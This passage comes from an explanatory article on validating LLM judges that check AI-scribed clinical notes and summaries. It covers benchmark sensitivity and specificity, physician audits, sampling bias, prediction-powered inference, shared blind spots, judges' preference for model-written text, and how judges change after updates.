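About four-fifths of the average rise came from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that had classified nearly every output as safe before training. The average for the other four models rose from 79 to 83 percent. After training, GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms but missed 21 percent of unsafe outputs, up from 17 percent, which is a bad trade-off for a safety check.

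On average, the trained judges missed 16 percent of unsafe outputs and flagged 23 percent of safe ones. Their F1 is high partly because about 55 percent of the benchmark was unsafe, as the published accuracy figures imply. A judge that called every output unsafe would have an F1 of about 71 percent, more than the five judges averaged before training.

In a clinic with 20 bad notes among 2,000, a judge with these average rates would catch about 17 of the bad notes and wrongly flag about 460 good ones. Its F1 would be about 7 percent, even though its ability to tell bad notes from good ones would be unchanged. A clinic should therefore ask a vendor for sensitivity and specificity instead of F1.

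Even those figures may not apply to a scribe's notes. Invented claims made up 46 percent of the errors in the benchmark and missing claims only 14 percent, whereas Asgari and colleagues found nine times as many omissions as hallucinations in drafted notes. Only 85 of the benchmark's 840 outputs came from conversations. On MEDEC, a separate test of medical error detection, the trained GPT-4o was right 63 percent of the time. The models are old, and current ones probably do better, but their sensitivity to rare errors in real notes still needs measuring.

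The comparison with a single expert uses 90 outputs, 15 from each task, that several physicians graded. The majority grade served as the reference, and a randomly chosen physician's grade represented the single expert. GPT-4o's score on the four risk grades was not meaningfully worse than the physician's, using a margin of five percentage points. The test somewhat favored the physician, whose own grade had helped set the majority grade. The result doesn't show that the model and the physician miss equally dangerous errors.

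### Judges of patient record summaries

Other researchers have tested automated judges against PDSQI-9, a scale for rating summaries of patients' records. It covers nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and whether the text stigmatises the patient. According to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), its developers used a modified Delphi process and tested the scale on summaries of three to five real notes per patient. Junior and senior physicians gave similar scores.

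Croxford and colleagues ran each automated judge seven times on 40 summaries and compared its median scores with those of seven physicians. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818, and the typical difference in score was zero. On a second task, summarising patients' diagnoses, the correlation was 0.710.

An automated judge can correlate highly with experts across nine qualities and still be weak on one of them. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six judges on German hospital texts. Agreement coefficients were often high, but the judge they chose for its close agreement with experts gave a different score from the expert panel in 57 percent of decisions. For report summaries, it mostly rated accuracy too high and thoroughness too low. A hospital that used this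 judge with a minimum accuracy score would pass summaries that its own experts would fail.

Pakull and colleagues also had the judges look for errors in letters to cancer patients. The judges found between 13 and 90 percent of the major or critical errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The judge that found the most missed 10 percent, with an interval of 5 to 18 percent, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall agreement with the experts was the lowest. It would be more useful for choosing which letters an expert reads than for approving letters on its own.

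Automated judges, like human reviewers, do better on narrower questions. For each of 30 patients, Grolleau and colleagues had senior physicians pick three facts that a discharge summary must contain. A jury of ten models then voted on whether each fact was present. For summaries by one system, the jury's kappa with a panel of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with an average of 0.67 for one physician against the other six. For a second system, the jury's kappa was only 0.02 higher than the physicians' average. The jury checks only the chosen facts, so it could miss an invented allergy elsewhere in the summary.

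*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1 percent agreement between its judge and physicians on real conversations in which patients asked an AI about their surgery. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. Counting agreement with any one expert inflates a judge's score, just as Doctronic's second opinions could only raise its agreement rate.

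### Two physician audits that rank the judges differently

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NPCBench*, tested 30 models on the care of nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. In one part, models answer 103 consultation questions in free text. The main judge, GPT-OSS-120B, checks each answer against a list of requirements and possible errors, 1,726 criteria in all. Physicians twice audited this judge and three others.

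For the targeted audit, the researchers chose answers that judges disagreed on or that concerned patient safety, along with some expected to score very high or very low. They started with 48 answers but dropped 17 that were cut off too early to grade, which left 548 verdicts on individual criteria. The expanded audit covered 1,013 verdicts on answers by nine models to the same six questions.

| Judge | Agreement in targeted audit | Kappa | Agreement in expanded audit | Kappa |
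| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.4% | 0.61 | 70.5% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.4% | 0.58 | 77.8% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 0.55 | 77.6% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.2% | 0.47 | 76.9% | 0.54 |

The main judge fell from best to worst in the expanded audit, with a sensitivity of 51.8 percent and a specificity of 85.8 percent. It missed nearly half of the criteria that physicians marked as true, which included both requirements that an answer had met and errors it contained. Missing a met requirement makes the answer's score too low and missing an error makes it too high, so the two mistakes can offset each other and leave a plausible total.

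When an audit oversamples disputed verdicts, its unweighted agreement rate does not describe all outputs. Suppose a judge agrees with physicians on 60 percent of 200 disputed notes and 99 percent of 1,800 ordinary ones, or 95 percent overall. An audit of 80 disputed and 20 ordinary notes would find about 68 percent agreement. The auditors could recover the overall figure by weighting each group by its share of all notes, as in any stratified sample, but only if they recorded how they selected the notes.

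In that example, the targeted audit makes the judge look worse than it is. But GPT-OSS-120B did better in the targeted audit, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. The mix of answers may be part of the reason, since almost half of the targeted verdicts concerned answers by GPT-5.1 and a quarter concerned answers by GPT-OSS-120B itself.

The expanded audit is broader but isn't a random sample either. The judge gave 51,780 verdicts across the 30 models, and physicians checked about 2 percent of that number, all on six questions. If the verdicts were independent, the interval for 70.5 percent agreement would be about 68 to 73 percent. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole cases, it widened to 66 to 78 percent.

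Pooling different kinds of criteria can also misrepresent how well the judge detects major errors. The average question has 3.3 criteria for major errors. If the judge had a specificity of 85.8 percent on each and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly report a major error in about 39 percent of flawless answers. It reported one in only 14.6 percent of GPT-5.1's answers. Its specificity for major errors must therefore be much higher than the pooled figure, and its sensitivity to them could also be very different. *AI Consilium* (2026) argues for validating judges separately on each criterion. It cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

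Du and colleagues found that a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4 percent of 3,864 items. They caution that the result may not hold for other models' outputs because, although the sample was large, all the items came from one model's responses. A hospital that buys a second scribe has reason to validate its judge again for the same reason.

### Letting the judge choose which notes experts read

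Suppose a scribe writes 2,000 notes in a month, 20 of them bad. A judge flags 100 notes, including 16 of the bad ones. Reviewers who read those 100 and recognise every error find all 16, whereas a random 100 would contain one bad note on average. This is a bigger gain than focused review achieved in pathology.

The other four bad notes are among the 1,900 that the judge passed. If reviewers read only the notes it flagged, they won't find any bad notes it missed, and it will appear perfect. A random sample of 100 unflagged notes has only a 19 percent chance of including any of the four. If reviewers find nothing wrong in that sample, up to 3 percent of the unflagged notes, or 57, could still be bad, and the judge might have caught only 16 of 73 bad notes.

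The estimate becomes more precise as months of reviews accumulate. Over a year, reviewers would find 192 bad notes among the flagged ones and perhaps 3 among 1,200 sampled unflagged ones. Those 3 represent about 57 bad notes among all the year's unflagged notes, so the judge's sensitivity would be about 77 percent. The interval is still wide, from 53 to 91 percent, and the calculation assumes that neither the scribe nor the judge changed during the year.

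The invented judge flags 4 percent of good notes, fewer than any judge with MedVAL training. The next table applies the benchmark's rates to the same 2,000 notes.

| Judge | Notes flagged | Bad notes caught | Bad notes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented judge | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, MedVAL training | 202 | 16 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, no MedVAL training | 292 | 17 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedVAL training | 508 | 17 | 3 |
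| Llama-3.2-3B, MedVAL training | 890 | 18 | 2 |

The last judge catches the most bad notes but flags almost half of the month's notes for review. The trained GPT-4o would give reviewers twice as much work as the invented judge, but if they read 202 random notes instead, they would find only two bad ones. Reviewing the notes a judge flags can therefore be a good use of time even when many are false alarms.

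The clinic should mix flagged and unflagged notes without telling reviewers which are which. Reviewers who know that the automated judge flagged a note may look harder for an error or defer to it, and either would distort the comparison between the judge and the reviewers.

### Prediction-powered inference

A clinic could also use the judge to estimate the error rate. The share of notes that the judge flags is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias with a random subset that experts also grade. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in the journal *Science*. If a bad output counts as 1 and a good one as 0, then

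estimated error rate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) in the random subset

Suppose the judge flags 700 of 10,000 outputs, or 7 percent. Experts grade a random 500 and find 25 bad ones, while the judge flagged 35 of the same 500. The average difference between the expert and judge results is −10/500, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated share of bad outputs is 7 − 2 = 5 percent. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this calculation doesn't need separate figures for the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

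The 500 expert grades alone would also give an estimate of 5 percent, but a less precise one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance, which simplifies to

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (θ − p)²]/m

Here *p* is the share of outputs the judge flags, *θ* the true error rate, *d* the share on which judge and expert disagree, *n* the number of outputs the judge grades and *m* the number of expert grades. The formula treats the two sets of outputs as separate samples, which makes little difference here. With an error rate of 5 percent and disagreement on 2 percent of outputs, the results are:

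| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of expert grades alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 expert grades, no judge | 0.97 points | 500 |
| With judge, all disagreements false alarms | 0.68 points | about 1,040 |
| With judge, disagreements evenly split | 0.67 points | about 1,060 |
| With judge, all disagreements misses | 0.65 points | about 1,130 |

The judge roughly doubles the value of the experts' work. In the last row it misses 40 percent of the bad outputs, which would make it unsafe on its own, but it still helps to estimate the error rate. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which varies less from sample to sample when the judge and expert seldom disagree.

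If the judge and the experts disagree about as often as errors occur, using the judge has no benefit. At an error rate of 5 percent, a judge with the trained GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity would disagree with experts on about 10 percent of outputs. Adding its grades would make the 500 expert grades only as informative as about 240 on their own, so the clinic would do better to ignore the judge. Power tuning refines the method by giving the judge's grades a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. With a weight of about 0.28, this judge would make the 500 expert grades as informative as about 620.

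According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the method can do worse than expert grades alone when experts have graded very few outputs. The paper's software requires at least 15 expert grades, but that minimum is far too low for rare errors. If 1 percent of notes are bad, a random sample of 15 has only a 14 percent chance of including at least one bad note.

Experts have to grade a random sample of the notes. If they graded only the notes the judge flagged, the estimate would exclude the judge's false alarms but also the errors it missed. Even with a random sample, the estimate will be too low if the experts miss errors themselves. If they notice 60 percent of bad notes and the true rate is 5 percent, the method will estimate 3 percent, however many outputs the judge reads.

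### Shared blind spots

A judge may overlook the same errors as the model it grades. Suppose a scribe's speech recognition transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams". A judge that compares the note with the transcript will find that they match. A better language model would not help unless something else in the conversation contradicted the dose, but a reviewer who listened to the recording could catch the error.

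Training can also pass one model's blind spots to another. In MedVAL, GPT-4o both plants the errors and grades them. If it plants a serious error but doesn't detect it when grading, the filter discards the example, so the new judge isn't trained to catch errors of that kind. Independent physicians graded the benchmark, which is a safeguard, but most of the outputs they saw were also produced by planting errors on request. None of these studies counted the natural errors that both the judge and the writing model missed, so the size of the problem is unknown.

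A common response is to use several judges from different companies, but the evidence for this is mixed. Grolleau and colleagues' jury agreed with physicians more than any single member did. But when Croxford and colleagues had judges discuss their scores, the best group's correlation with physicians was 0.768, below the 0.818 of one judge alone. In one case, two judges each gave a summary's organisation the top score and settled on it, although the physicians' median was 3 out of 5. Pakull and colleagues found no clear benefit from combining models. As with human panels, extra judges help only if they miss different problems.

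Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, raise a more basic objection, that judging models with models is circular. They argue that a model that knew enough medicine to judge the output would be better used for the original task. All but Kaya work for a company that sells medical models, though the argument doesn't depend on that. One answer is that checking a finished note against a transcript can be easier than writing it. But if a vendor already uses a judge to correct drafts, a clinic that runs the same judge on the finished notes will find few of the remaining errors, because the judge has already missed them once.

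### Preference for model-written text

Judges may also favour text written by models from their own family. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites early research documenting this bias and a preference for longer answers. Philipp and colleagues looked for the family bias in nine judges of German medical answers and concluded that bias was one reason to keep physicians involved. The judges also rarely declined to give a verdict.

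Pakull and colleagues' results suggest that automated judges favour model-written text in general, not only their own. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6 percent of comparisons and the model's in 7.4 percent, while the judge chosen for this task preferred the model's in 33.7 percent. One of the six judges had generated the summaries, but others favoured them more than it did, so a preference for its own output can't be the main cause. Choosing a judge from another company would therefore not remove the bias.

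Croxford and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own summaries. Which model had written a summary made no detectable difference to how well two judges agreed with physicians. GPT-4o graded its own summaries more harshly than another judge did, but that comparison is weak evidence because a judge that grades all summaries strictly can still grade its own a little less strictly. A constant bias matters less for a clinic with one scribe than for a comparison between models, since the clinic can use expert grades to correct for it. It matters more if the clinic uses the judge to compare the scribe's notes with notes written by physicians.

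### When the judge changes

An update can change how strictly a judge grades. Direct evidence on updates is scarce, but Pakull and colleagues tested two variants of the same Qwen model with the same instructions. One found 90 percent of the clinical errors, while the other, which reasons at length before answering, found only 62 percent. Replacing the written rules with worked examples also changed how many errors some judges found. Changing only the random seed changed judges' verdicts on 6 to 10 percent of the items they checked for errors.

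Suppose the clinic keeps using its old correction of −2 points after an update to the judge. The new judge flags 4 percent of outputs instead of 7, so the clinic reports that the error rate has fallen from 5 to 2 percent, even though the notes may be no better than before. Updates to the scribe can also make the old correction wrong, because they may introduce errors that the judge flags at a different rate.

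Hospitals that run an open-weight judge on their own computers can keep the same version as long as they like. Pakull and colleagues also recommend storing the model version, instructions and random seed with each verdict. A clinic can then run a new judge on old notes that experts have graded. Building a set of graded notes takes work. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' grades for 1,876 summaries to train their models.

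Old notes can't reveal new kinds of error, so experts also have to keep grading a random sample of current notes, including ones the judge passed. If the clinic reviews 100 unflagged notes a month and the judge starts missing 40 bad notes instead of 4, the sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 8 missed notes, the chance is only 35 percent, so the clinic would need a larger sample after each update to notice the smaller change quickly.
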